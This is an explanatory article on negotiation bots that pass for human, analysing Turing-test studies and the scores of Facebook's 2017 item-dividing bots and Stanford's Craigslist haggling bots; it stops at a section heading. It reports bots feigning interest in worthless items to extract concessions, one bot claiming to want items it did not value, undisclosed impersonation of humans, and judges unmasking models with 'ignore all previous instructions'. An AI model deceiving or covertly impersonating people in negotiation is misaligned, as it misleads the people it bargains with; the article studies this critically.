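# Negotiation bots that pass for human, and whether they reliably get what they are after

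## What a negotiation session measures, and what passing for human means

A negotiation bot is a computer program that bargains with a person, or with another program, over a price, a division of goods or the terms of a contract. Since 2017, several such programs have bargained with people who took them for other people, in settings that range from a toy exercise with books, hats and balls to the board game Diplomacy. Their makers often report both that the deals were good and that few people noticed they were bargaining with a machine. These are separate findings, because it is unclear how much mistaking a bot for a person shows about the bot's ability to get the result its makers want.

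Passing for human means very little on its own. Sounding human, getting good results and pursuing a goal are separate properties, and a conversation can show any of them without the others. For example, a script that answers every offer for a sofa with "sorry, I really can't go below 300" may well sound like a person in a short chat, and it will sell at a good price if buyers happen to be keen. But it isn't pursuing a goal, because it would send the same line even if its owner had to be rid of the sofa by tonight. Goal-directedness, for which researchers have formal measures, is the extent to which a system uses its abilities to bring about a particular result and changes its behavior when that result changes. A bot can be highly goal-directed and still do badly, for instance if it pushes for a high price in every message and drives most buyers away.

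A good result also may not show how a negotiator achieved it. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes an experiment in which groups of humans and groups of language models (the text-producing systems behind modern chatbots) earned about the same in total. The models made cautious proposals, which their partners usually accepted. The humans asked for more, and their partners refused more often.

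### The arithmetic of a deal

Suppose Ana has a piano to sell and Ben wants one. If they fail to agree, a dealer will collect Ana's piano and pay her $600, while Ben can buy an equally good one elsewhere for $900, delivery included. A negotiator's fallback value is what they get without a deal. Textbooks call it the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". A rational negotiator accepts nothing worse. Delivering the piano would cost Ana $40, whereas Ben would have to pay movers $150.

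Say they settle on $700, and Ben arranges the move. Ana is $100 better off than with the dealer, and Ben spends $850 in all, $50 less than his alternative. Each side's gain over its fallback value is its surplus. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models, defines surplus as sᵢ(ω) = uᵢ(ω) − bᵢ, where ω is the deal, uᵢ(ω) is what the deal is worth to party i, and bᵢ is that party's fallback value. The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that give everyone a positive surplus. Here it contains every price between $600 and $750 if Ben moves the piano, and between $640 and $900 if Ana does.

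The $700 deal lies inside the zone but is still a poor one. Both sides would gain by switching to $760 with Ana delivering, which would give her a surplus of $120 and Ben $140. A deal is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The $760 deal is Pareto optimal, but so is $890 with delivery, which leaves Ana with $250 and Ben with $10. Pareto optimality therefore does not show which side bargained well.

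If the dealer raises the offer to $950, no price suits both sides, so the zone is empty and the right result is no deal. Zhu and colleagues screened models with a case like this and kept those that reliably walked away. The agreement rate, the share of sessions that end in a deal, is therefore ambiguous, because a bot that agrees to everything would have a perfect rate.

It also matters what a researcher does with the sessions that fail. The score in agreed deals averages only the sessions that ended in a deal. The overall score averages all of them and counts each failure at the fallback value:

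overall score = (agreement rate × score in agreed deals) + (failure rate × fallback value)

Suppose two invented bots each bargain with 100 people and get 2 points whenever they fail to reach a deal. A tough bot closes 50 deals at an average of 8 points, and a mild bot closes 90 at an average of 6. The tough bot averages 2 points more per agreed deal, but across all 100 sessions it averages 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.0, while the mild bot averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. If failing to reach a deal is worth 4 points instead, the tough bot leads overall, 6.0 to 5.8. Whether toughness raises the overall score therefore depends on the value of ending without a deal, which the average for agreed deals leaves out. That average also leaves out stubborn partners. The tough bot's 50 deals come from people who gave way to it, so the two bots' averages describe different sets of people.

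The pattern appears in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which reports tests of several versions of a Facebook bot on human partners. A session was worth at most 10 points, and a failed session scored zero. The version with the highest score in agreed deals, 8.0, reached agreement in only 57.2 percent of sessions, so its overall score was 4.6. Another version scored 7.1 in agreed deals and 5.2 overall.

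### How anyone knows that people did not notice

Claims that a bot passed for human rest on very different kinds of evidence. The weakest is non-detection, which means that participants did not volunteer any suspicion. The remark by Lewis and colleagues that "few appeared to realize" they faced machines is evidence of this kind. People who join a paid study to strike deals have little reason to announce a suspicion. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), an experiment on romance scams, participants chatted with a human and with a language model, and some reported brief doubts about the model along the way. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a machine, 20 of 22 participants picked the right one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Choosing between two candidates in hindsight is easy, but participants had evidently noticed differences that they had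 not acted on.

Asking people afterwards is better, but their answers are hard to interpret. In *Who are you?* (2026), a system impersonated a particular person in a text game, and 6 of 20 participants (30 percent) reported suspicion when the researchers asked directly whether any player might have been an AI. The question itself may have planted the idea, and some people will say yes about anyone.

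Researchers can also ask participants to rate how human a partner seemed, say from 1 to 7. Ratings capture doubts too mild for a yes-or-no answer and allow different bots to be compared on one scale. But they don't reliably show whether a participant thought the partner was a machine. Someone may give a curt partner a 3 without ever suspecting a machine, or give a fluent partner a 6 while being fairly sure it is one. A bot's average rating of 5 becomes informative when participants have also rated real people in the same role.

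The strongest evidence comes from an identification test, in which participants must say whether their partner was human or machine and some of the partners really are human. Including human partners makes it possible to measure how often people suspect a machine when there isn't one. For example, if 8 of 100 people who bargain with a bot suspect a machine, and 6 of another 100 who bargain with a real person also do, the 8 percent can't be treated as a detection rate because people suspect real humans almost as often. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −5 to +9, so the bot could arouse less suspicion than a person or noticeably more. Detecting a true difference of 2 points would take roughly 2,500 people in each group.

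Under these conditions, suspicion hardly depended on whether the partner was a bot or a person. It would be wrong to say the bot "fooled 92 percent", because by the same measure the real person fooled 94 percent. Participants were not asked to tell whether their partner was a bot, so the results don't show that they were unable to.

Real figures can look much like the invented ones. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people who had worked in teams with undisclosed AI members identified AI teammates as AI in 30.8 percent of cases and mistook human teammates for AI in 27.6 percent. Psychologists often combine two such rates into one number, d′ ("d-prime"), by converting each to a score on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell AI from humans. The invented example gives 0.15. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational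 signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) reports 0.117, with an interval that includes zero, from 1,572 judgments by 786 people who had just worked together over text.

### Turing's designs and their modern versions

The formal version of the identification test goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and must work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern form, a judge questions one human and one machine and picks the human. Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than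 a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Later organizers have sometimes treated that forecast as a pass mark.

The two-player design drops the human rival, so the judge faces one partner at a time. Turing mentioned it in 1950 as a kind of oral examination and described it more fully in a BBC radio discussion broadcast in January 1952. In the published discussion, Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a jury replaces the single interrogator. It judges many times, sometimes facing a real man. The machine passes only if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. The jury may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks", as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

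A three-player test is harder to pass because the judge can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine, whereas a judge who meets partners one at a time can call them all human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-player form. Each judge questioned both sides on a split screen for five minutes and then had to choose which one was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judge and as human witness over 1,023 games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added 396 games of fifteen minutes each. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human; guessing would yield 50 percent.

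| Machine | Instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% | – |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | fixed rules | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% | – |

ELIZA was included to check that judges could spot a weak machine, and mostly they could. The persona instructions had the model answer as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The minimal instructions were that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included some background on the game and recent news.

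Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time, more often than guessing would produce, presumably because it better matched their idea of a person. With minimal instructions, the same model fell to 36 percent, although those instructions stated the aim. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen commented that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The model could produce the behavior and had the goal in its instructions, but a researcher still had to supply the strategy for using that ability to reach the goal.

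That help is no longer always necessary. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had the model write its own role instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, with no time limit, and expected the model to fail. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few verdicts, the judges may still have had a moderate ability to tell the model from a human. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right.

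*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) also removed the time limit, but its interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. The researchers suspect that short limits explain the earlier passes, though the length of a game did not predict accuracy in their own data. Their result deserves some weight, but less than the title suggests, because GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed and their instructions asked for formal language, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona. Results from text also don't carry over to speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse aloud, human judges were right about 73 percent of the time.

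Even a machine that clearly passes for human may not be pursuing a goal. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in an enormous table of stored conversations. Jack Copeland, introducing a reprint of Turing's paper, answers that no actual computer could store and search such a table. Imitation models raise the same problem in bargaining without needing such a table. An imitation model learns to produce what a person would probably say next, with no reward for the result, so it can sound like a haggler without pursuing any price.

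Jones and Bergen's judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and their whole task was to find it, whereas a negotiator's task is to get a deal. People get better at this search with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils hunting for an AI player improved from round to round and did better on the second day. The judges who did best against the language models typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, and a buyer who wants a discount has no reason to do either. Bargaining also keeps the conversation on a narrow subject, which gives a bot fewer chances to slip up. A bot that goes unnoticed in a negotiation has therefore passed an easier test than the one in the table. Even passing the harder test is no evidence of how well a bot bargains, since the judges and witnesses in those games had nothing to trade.

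## Facebook's item-dividing bots, 2017

In June 2017, Facebook's AI research laboratory released four bots that bargained with people in plain English over imaginary books, hats and balls. The researchers told those people their partners were human. Lewis and colleagues presented the work that September at a language-processing conference in Copenhagen. This is a good first case because the game gives every session an exact score and the four bots differ in how much that score influences their choice of words.

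### The game and its human players

Two players see the same pool of five to seven books, hats and balls and must divide all of it. Each player has private point values for the items, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They type messages until one marks the deal as done, and then each separately enters who gets what. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if the players give up, which they may do after ten turns.

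Each player's fallback value is therefore zero, so a player who refuses a deal worth even 1 point ends up with less. Some split always gives both players points, so a zone of possible agreement always exists.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each. In one example, the first player valued three books at 1 point each, two hats at 3 each and a ball at 1, while the partner valued them at 2, 1 and 2. The first player asked for the books and the hats, the partner wanted the ball and one book, and the first player agreed. After these three messages, the first player had 8 points and the partner had 4.

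*Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, shows two people trading threats of no deal before one gives in. Overall, 80.1 percent of the human pairs reached a deal, and 76.9 percent of those deals were Pareto optimal.

### Four ways of choosing a message

**The imitation bot** learned only to continue a conversation the way people had. It was a recurrent neural network, a program that reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. Each human dialogue supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. The network received six numbers, the count and point value of each kind of item, and learned to predict every word that followed, including the partner's. It also learned to predict the division that the players entered at the end. Training minimized this quantity:

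L = − Σ log p(word | earlier words, g) − 0.5 × Σ log p(division | dialogue, g)

Here g stands for the six numbers, and p is the probability the network gave to what people typed or entered. The formula does not include the points a player earned. People who value hats highly tend to ask for hats, so the bot asked for them too, but its training did not reward it for getting them.

The resulting bot gave in easily. On one of Lewis's slides, it answers a demand for everything with "Sounds good to me!" This happened partly because the bot favored likely replies. People have few ways to accept an offer and many ways to phrase a counteroffer, so any particular acceptance is more likely than any particular counteroffer.

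The sampling method probably made this worse. The researchers wanted less erratic output, so they doubled the scores that determine each word's probability, which amounts to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. Suppose people in a given situation begin their reply with "deal" 40 percent of the time and spread the other 60 percent evenly over 30 other openings. After squaring and rescaling, "deal" comes up about 93 percent of the time.

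**The reward-trained bot** began as a copy of the imitation bot and then practiced in 4,086 simulated conversations. Its partner throughout was a frozen imitation model, so this was self-play against an earlier version of itself. The method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it collects. After each conversation, every word the bot had produced received a share of credit or blame:

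credit for word t = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

In this formula, r is the bot's score in that conversation, μ is its running average so far, T is the length of the conversation, and γ is 0.95. Training then made words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely. If the average so far is 6 and a deal brings 8, the last word gets +2 and a word 20 places earlier gets about +0.7. If the negotiation fails, the last word gets −6, which is a heavy penalty. But a bot learns caution from this penalty only if its practice partner sometimes refuses.

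When both bots learned, they drifted from English into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", because the reward depended only on how the items were divided. Lewis and colleagues therefore froze one bot while the other learned, and added a round of training on human dialogues after every four reward updates. Press stories that summer claimed that alarmed researchers had shut down bots with a secret language. Snopes corrected the stories, citing Lewis's statement that there was no panic and no shutdown, only a change to the experiment.

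**The rollout bot** used the imitation network with no further training and changed only how it picked a message. A rollout is a simulated continuation of the conversation. At each turn the bot did the following:

1. It drew 10 candidate messages from the network.
2. For each candidate, it let the network write the rest of the conversation, both sides included, 5 times.
3. It computed the points that each simulated ending would bring and multiplied them by the probability of that division, since a mismatch between the two players' entries scores zero.
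4. It averaged the 5 results and sent the candidate with the highest average.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a partner who offers the bot one book and wants everything else. If the bot accepts with thanks, each simulated ending earns it 1 point. If it refuses and demands all three hats, the partner agrees in one simulated ending, worth 9 points, and offers two hats in another, worth 6. The average of 7.5 is higher than 1, so the bot refuses. The imitation bot might well have accepted, because people often do.

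The simulation doesn't have the partner's point values, which are private. The network writes the partner's simulated replies from the conversation so far and the bot's own values, so these replies are guesses at what a person might type next.

**The combined bot** used rollouts on top of the reward-trained network. It optimized for points both in training and at each turn of the negotiation, each time against a simulated partner.

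### What the bots earned from people

The researchers then had all four bots bargain with Mechanical Turk workers, using item pools and values that the networks had not seen in training. The scores below are out of 10, with the bot's score first.

| Bot | Overall score | Agreement rate | Score in agreed deals | Pareto optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 66.2% |
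| Reward-trained | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 69.1% |
| Rollout | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 78.3% |
| Combined | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 82.4% |

The combined bot averaged 8.0 points per agreed deal but 4.6 across all sessions, because 42.8 percent of its sessions ended without a deal and earned no points (0.572 × 8.0 = 4.6). The same calculation for its human partners gives 4.1, slightly less than the 4.2 in the table. This difference is too small to matter, though rounding doesn't explain it.

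Reward training and rollouts were both meant to raise the bot's own score. The imitation bot with rollouts did best, at 5.2 points. Adding reward training lowered that score to 4.6, and it lowered the plain imitation bot's score from 4.7 to 4.3.

Lewis and colleagues write that agents trained with reinforcement learning outperformed their imitation counterparts in negotiations with humans. The reward-trained bot did score higher in agreed deals, by 6.4 to 6.2. The margin between bot and partner also improved, rising in Lewis's slides from −1.1 for the imitation bot to −0.7 for the reward-trained bot, −0.2 for the rollout bot and +0.4 for the combined bot. But the combined bot's margin was better because its partners did worse. People averaged 5.8 points with the imitation bot and only 4.2 with the combined bot, which scored no higher than the imitation bot and so was no better at its task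 of collecting points.

The scores have no reported margins of error, and they vary widely between sessions because each session earns a bot either nothing or about 7 points. The rollout bot leads the imitation bot by 0.5 points. If scores within agreed deals have a standard deviation of about 2, it would take roughly 350 sessions per bot to distinguish a difference of that size from chance at the usual 95 percent level. The imitation and combined bots, at 4.7 and 4.6, are effectively tied.

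In the blog post announcing the work, Facebook said the combined bot's performance "matched that of human negotiators", because it got better deals about as often as worse ones. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, was more careful in The Verge's *Chatbots are dumb, but wait until they learn how to negotiate*, calling the best models' scores "Certainly not better, but certainly not much worse." The combined bot did do about as well as its partners in the same sessions, but those partners had also lost 42.8 percent of their sessions. A fairer standard is the average people earned when both players were human, which was 6.0 in the collected dialogues.

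Whether the bots fell short of that standard depends on whether the 6.0 average includes failed deals. The paper doesn't specify, but its other figures suggest that it does. If the average covered only agreed deals, two people would have shared 12.0 points per deal, less than the 12.4 shared by two imitation bots. That would be odd, because 76.9 percent of the human deals were Pareto optimal, against 49.6 percent of the bots' deals. If failed deals count as zero, people earned 6.0 ÷ 0.801 = 7.5 points each in agreed deals, or 15.0 per pair. That is close to the 14.5 and 15.1 points that people shared with the rollout and combined bots, at similar rates of Pareto optimality.

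*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) later made this less certain by calculating that the highest possible average in the game is 7.5 points per player. People could have averaged that much only if the sessions they failed to close were mostly those with little to share. On the likelier reading, every bot scored at least 0.8 points below human players. On the other reading, the human overall score was 0.801 × 6.0 = 4.8, and the rollout bot slightly exceeded it.

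### The simulated partner and the real one

The same four bots had also played against the imitation model, and there the results look very different.

| Bot | Overall score vs imitation model | Overall score vs people | Agreement with imitation model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 87.9% | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 | 4.3 | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Rollout | 7.3 | 5.2 | 92.9% | 72.1% |
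| Combined | 8.3 | 4.6 | 94.4% | 57.2% |

Optimizing for points raised both the score and the agreement rate against the imitation model, but every form of it lowered the agreement rate against people. The combined bot's overall score was 3.7 points lower with people than with simulated partners. Its score in agreed deals fell only from 8.8 to 8.0, so the additional failures to reach a deal account for about 3.1 of those 3.7 points.

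The combined bot was as goal-directed with people as with the simulation. It ranked its messages by expected points in both cases, and different item values would have led to a different ranking. But it failed to predict how people would respond. The imitation model had learned from people who mostly settled within a few turns, and it agreed even more easily than they did. A bot that practices with such a partner learns that it loses little by holding firm.

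Lewis showed one session that clearly combines firmness with poor prediction. The bot typed "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person proposed other splits, asked "Are you reading what I am saying ?", and finally typed "No deal". Lewis and colleagues note that repeating a demand worked better on the imitation model than on people. The combined bot's conversations with people were also longer, averaging 7.2 turns compared with 5.3 for the imitation bot.

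The combined bot also annoyed people by opening messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counteroffer. The researchers explain that in the human dialogues, messages that begin with "I agree" usually come near the end, and the other player rarely bargains further. In simulation, therefore, putting those words before an offer makes acceptance look more likely. The words had predicted the end of a negotiation because people used them when they were actually agreeing. That connection no longer held once the bot attached them to new demands, but the simulated partner could not detect the change.

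Both habits sometimes worked. In one session a book was worth 6 points to the bot, a hat 4 and three balls nothing, and the bot asked for the book and the hat. The person refused and asked for the book. The bot replied "Ok" and then repeated its original demand in other words. The person accepted after checking that they would get all the balls. The bot scored 10 and the person 6.

People who refused a deal gave up points, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that people often preferred no deal to giving in to an uncompromising opponent. They may be right, but workers may have had little to lose by refusing. During data collection, workers earned the bonus only for maximal scores. If the same pay applied in the tests, a worker who turned down a deal worth 4 points lost no money and saved some time. Some failures also weren't refusals, because a session failed when the two final entries didn't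 match. The paper doesn't separate these cases.

The gap between simulated and human partners persisted with GPT-3.5, a much larger language model than those of 2017. Liao and colleagues had it play the same game against itself in rounds of 500 games, and after each round they trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores. After ten rounds, it reached agreement in 96.4 percent of games with its own copy and 76.5 percent of games with people. It scored 5.8 with the copy and 4.9 with people. The human players were workers who earned 20 cents per point, so refusing a deal did cost them money. The researchers attribute only part of the gap to mistakes by these players.

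In two classroom games described by Zhu and colleagues, about 92 percent of sessions between students and language-model agents ended in a deal. Reward training has also become much more effective. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model trained this way obtained more than twice the surplus of far larger ones and still performed well against hostile personas. But these personas are simulated, and in 2017 the bot that scored best in simulation was the one people refused most often. Developers later tried to limit this problem by separating the choice of offer from its wording or, as with the Diplomacy player Cicero, by keeping the system close to a model of human behavior.

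### How much the participants noticed

The paper's only evidence on whether participants detected the bots is a parenthetical remark that "few appeared to realize" they faced machines. Lewis and colleagues do not say whether they asked participants about this, how many did realize, or how that number varied by bot.

Later public statements were more confident than the paper. Facebook wrote in its post that "most people did not realize they were talking to a bot", and treated this as a sign that the bots had learned to hold fluent conversations. Batra told The Verge that for the most part people "didn't notice". These statements describe what participants thought, which nobody is reported to have asked them, while the paper describes how participants came across to the researchers.

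It is hard to tell from a transcript whether someone suspected a bot. The person who typed "Are you reading what I am saying ?" may have suspected one, but may equally have pictured a careless worker clicking through tasks for 15 cents, the natural explanation for someone who had just been promised a human partner. Kaheer Suleman, a researcher at Microsoft-owned Maluuba, told The Verge that workers on the site want to finish quickly and don't put much effort into their language. An abrupt or inattentive bot therefore fits in easily among them.

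The bots often repeated sentences that people had typed while playing the same game. When the imitation bot talked to a copy of itself, 76 percent of its messages appeared word for word in the training dialogues. A bot that reuses human messages needs little skill at impersonation to pass unnoticed for five or six turns.

The researchers measured how closely the bots' language matched human text, but did not use human judges. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a network better predicts the words people used. The imitation bot scored 5.47, about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely words, and the reward-trained bot scored 5.86. For the other measure, each bot ranked 2,083 human messages by how readily it would send them at a given point, and the researchers recorded the rank of the message a person had actually sent. The average rank was 522 for the imitation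 bot, 518 for the reward-trained bot, 844 for the rollout bot and 860 for the combined bot.

Lewis and colleagues call the imitation bot's responses the most human-like. Its perplexity supports this, although the reward-trained bot is marginally ahead in the ranking. The imitation bot also had the largest deficit against people, 4.7 points to 5.8, whereas the combined bot came last in the ranking and was the only one to outscore its partners. This pattern is partly built into the measure because, as the researchers point out, a bot that holds out where most people would settle will rank the human reply low even if its own English is perfect. The numbers therefore don't show that the combined bot sounded more like a machine, and without a count of suspicious participants for each bot, it isn't possible to check whether people noticed the combined bot more often.

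GPT-3.5, which could write fluently on almost any subject, shows even more clearly that fluency doesn't ensure success in negotiation. Before Liao and colleagues trained it on the game, it averaged 0.8 points with people and reached agreement in 13.3 percent of games. It did poorly largely because it invented items, lost track of its own point values and entered divisions that didn't match its partner's.

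### Feigned interest and the claim of deception

The project's best-known finding is that the bots learned to deceive. In the main example, the combined bot and a person divided two hats, four books and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the books and ball were worth nothing to it. For the person, each hat was worth 2 points, the ball 2 and each book 1. The bot first asked for everything except the ball, including the books. When the person refused, the bot said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person accepted, and the bot scored 10 points to the person's 6.

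Lewis and colleagues interpret this as the bot feigning interest in the books, which let it appear to compromise later by giving them up. They write that their agents "have *learnt to deceive* without any explicit human design". They describe deceit as a complex skill that involves forming hypotheses about another's beliefs and that children learn relatively late. Facebook also says in its post that the tactic was "discovered by the bot".

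The rollout procedure can produce the same conversation without any hypothesis about anyone's beliefs. The network proposes ten messages like those people send, which often include large opening demands. The simulated endings that follow a large demand often leave the bot with both hats, so the demand gets a high average score and the bot sends it. After the refusal, the bot runs the procedure again on the longer conversation, and a request for just the hats scores highest. Giving up the books doesn't lower the bot's score, because they are worth no points to it. Some of the simulated endings at the first turn may have included this concession, but the bot doesn't keep them between turns, so it has no stored plan to carry out.

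Chance may also have played a part. Asking for everything except the ball and asking for only the hats can both end in 10 points, and with five simulated endings per message, either request can look better by luck. The bot will therefore sometimes ask for books that are worth nothing to it, which looks like a bluff to a partner who can't see its values.

The researchers' reading has some support. The bot chose its message according to a forecast of the partner's replies, so the effect on the partner was part of the reason for the choice. If deception requires only that a system send misleading messages because they tend to bring better results, the bot might qualify, provided that its message was misleading. An offer to trade the ball for everything else doesn't assert that the books are valuable, even if the partner is likely to infer it. Lewis's slides contain a stronger case, under the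 heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". There the bot claimed to want hats, although a different item was the only one worth anything to it.

The claim that the bots discovered the tactic is harder to defend, because it was already present in the human dialogues. In the sample conversation in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Deal or No Deal Negotiator*, which describes the published data, a player opens with "i love basketball and reading". The three books were worth nothing to that player, the two balls 1 point each, and the single hat 8. A few messages later the player gave up the books and balls and took the hat. Such openings may have been rare, since Lewis and colleagues describe the workers as generally honest, but a network that learns to imitate those workers can pick them up, and the reward would then have favored a tactic that came from people.

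Counting how often the bots asked for worthless items could help decide between these accounts. If the combined bot did so more often than the imitation bot in comparable positions, optimizing for points would have encouraged the behavior. If the rates were about the same, the combined bot was probably copying people. Lewis and colleagues mention "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no rate for any of the four bots or the human players.

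## Haggling bots rated for payoff and human-likeness, 2018 to 2024

Facebook's reward-trained bots repeated their demands until many people gave up, and the training damaged their English unless the researchers kept correcting it. Between 2018 and 2024, groups at Stanford, the University of Southern California and Columbia tried to fix these faults and tested the results on people. The Stanford and Columbia groups also asked participants how human their partner seemed. Researchers have since largely replaced such purpose-built systems with general language models that follow a written prompt, and the Columbia study already used one such model for comparison.

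### Choosing the move before the words

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, blamed the damaged English on a design in which one network chose both what to offer and how to word it. For a more realistic task than dividing hats, they took 1,402 listings from Craigslist, a classified-ads site, and had Mechanical Turk workers play buyer and seller in 6,682 dialogues. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50, 70 or 90 percent of it. In one dialogue, a worker selling a ten-year-old television for $275 turned down $150 and proposed $245 with free delivery, and the two settled on $225 delivered.

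The Stanford bot had three parts. A parser used simple rules to reduce each incoming message to a coarse move, so that "How about $150?" became propose(150). A manager, a neural network, chose the next move from fewer than ten kinds and added a price where needed. A generator then found a sentence that a person had typed at a similar point and filled in the new price. Reward training changed only the manager, so it could not make the sentences worse. Cicero, the 2022 Diplomacy bot, also combined planning with a controllable text generator.

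He and colleagues tried three rewards: the bot's own utility, equality between the two sides, and the length of the conversation. On Craigslist, they defined the buyer's utility as

utility = (m − p) / (m − t)

where p is the final price, t is the buyer's target, and m is the midpoint between the target and the listing price. The seller's utility is the same number with the opposite sign. The television's buyer had a target of $192, which puts the midpoint at $233.50, so the $225 deal gave the buyer about 0.2 and the seller about −0.2. The free delivery counted for nothing. A failed session scored −1 in training, the same as a buyer paying the full listing price.

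The researchers used each reward to train the three-part design and a single network that wrote word by word. Each of these bots practiced against a fixed imitation model. For comparison, the researchers included the imitation version of both designs and a rule-guided bot, which imitated people's choice of move but set its Craigslist prices by splitting the difference. Workers then bargained with one of the nine bots or with another worker, and rated their partner from 1 to 5. The same systems also played Facebook's item-dividing game.

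| Partner | Craigslist: rating | Utility | Agreement | Item game: rating | Points, own vs other side | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 4.6 | 5.5 vs 5.3 | 78% |
| Imitation, word by word | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 3.8 | 4.7 vs 5.0 | 70% |
| Imitation, three-part | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 3.2 | 5.2 vs 5.0 | 67% |
| Rule-guided | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 4.2 | 5.2 vs 5.2 | 72% |
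| Utility reward, word by word | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 1.7 | 2.9 vs 1.8 | 33% |
| Utility reward, three-part | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 2.8 | 3.3 vs 2.3 | 38% |
| Fairness reward, word by word | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | 3.2 | 5.7 vs 5.9 | 79% |
| Fairness reward, three-part | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | 3.5 | 4.2 vs 5.4 | 77% |
| Length reward, word by word | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | 1.6 | 3.4 vs 2.9 | 48% |
| Length reward, three-part | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 vs 3.1 | 54% |

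The bots with the highest payoffs seemed less human-like than the rule-guided bot. On Craigslist, both bots with the utility reward averaged a payoff of 1.00, meaning they got exactly the price they wanted, and people rated their human-likeness 1.7 and 2.8. The rule-guided bot scored only 0.23 on payoff but had the highest human-likeness rating of any bot, 3.6. It was also rated the most human-like bot in the item game, where a bot that the researchers had rewarded for fairness had the highest payoff.

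The Craigslist utilities evidently cover only sessions that ended in a deal, since the word-by-word utility bot averages 1.00 despite failing in 69 percent of its sessions. If each failure counts as −1, as in training, that bot's overall score is 0.31 × 1.00 − 0.69 = −0.38, and the rule-guided bot has the highest score of the nine, −0.08. If each failure counts as 0, the utility bot beats the rule-guided bot, 0.31 to 0.17. The players were given no value for ending without a deal, so neither calculation is more correct than the other.

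Separating moves from words kept the three-part bots coherent. By contrast, three sentences made up 81.6 percent of the word-by-word utility bot's output, and the word-by-word bots trained on the other two rewards used only three sentences between them and otherwise said nothing. He and colleagues also conclude that the three-part bots optimized their different goals, but their figures only partly support this. In six comparisons (three rewards, two games), the reward-trained three-part bot did better than its imitation version at its own goal only twice, in utility per agreed Craigslist deal and in length in the item game. With the utility reward, it earned 3.3 points in the item game, compared with 5.2 for the imitation version. The researchers blame a practice partner that gave in too easily, a problem Facebook's bots also had.

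A bot's results do not necessarily show what it was trained to pursue. The three-part bot with the length reward averaged 0.89 in agreed Craigslist deals, although its reward did not depend on the price. In one session it offered $36 four times for a $60 fitness tracker, while the seller would go no lower than $50. Repeating an offer lengthens the conversation, and it also gets a very good price whenever the seller gives way.

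### What a rating adds to non-detection

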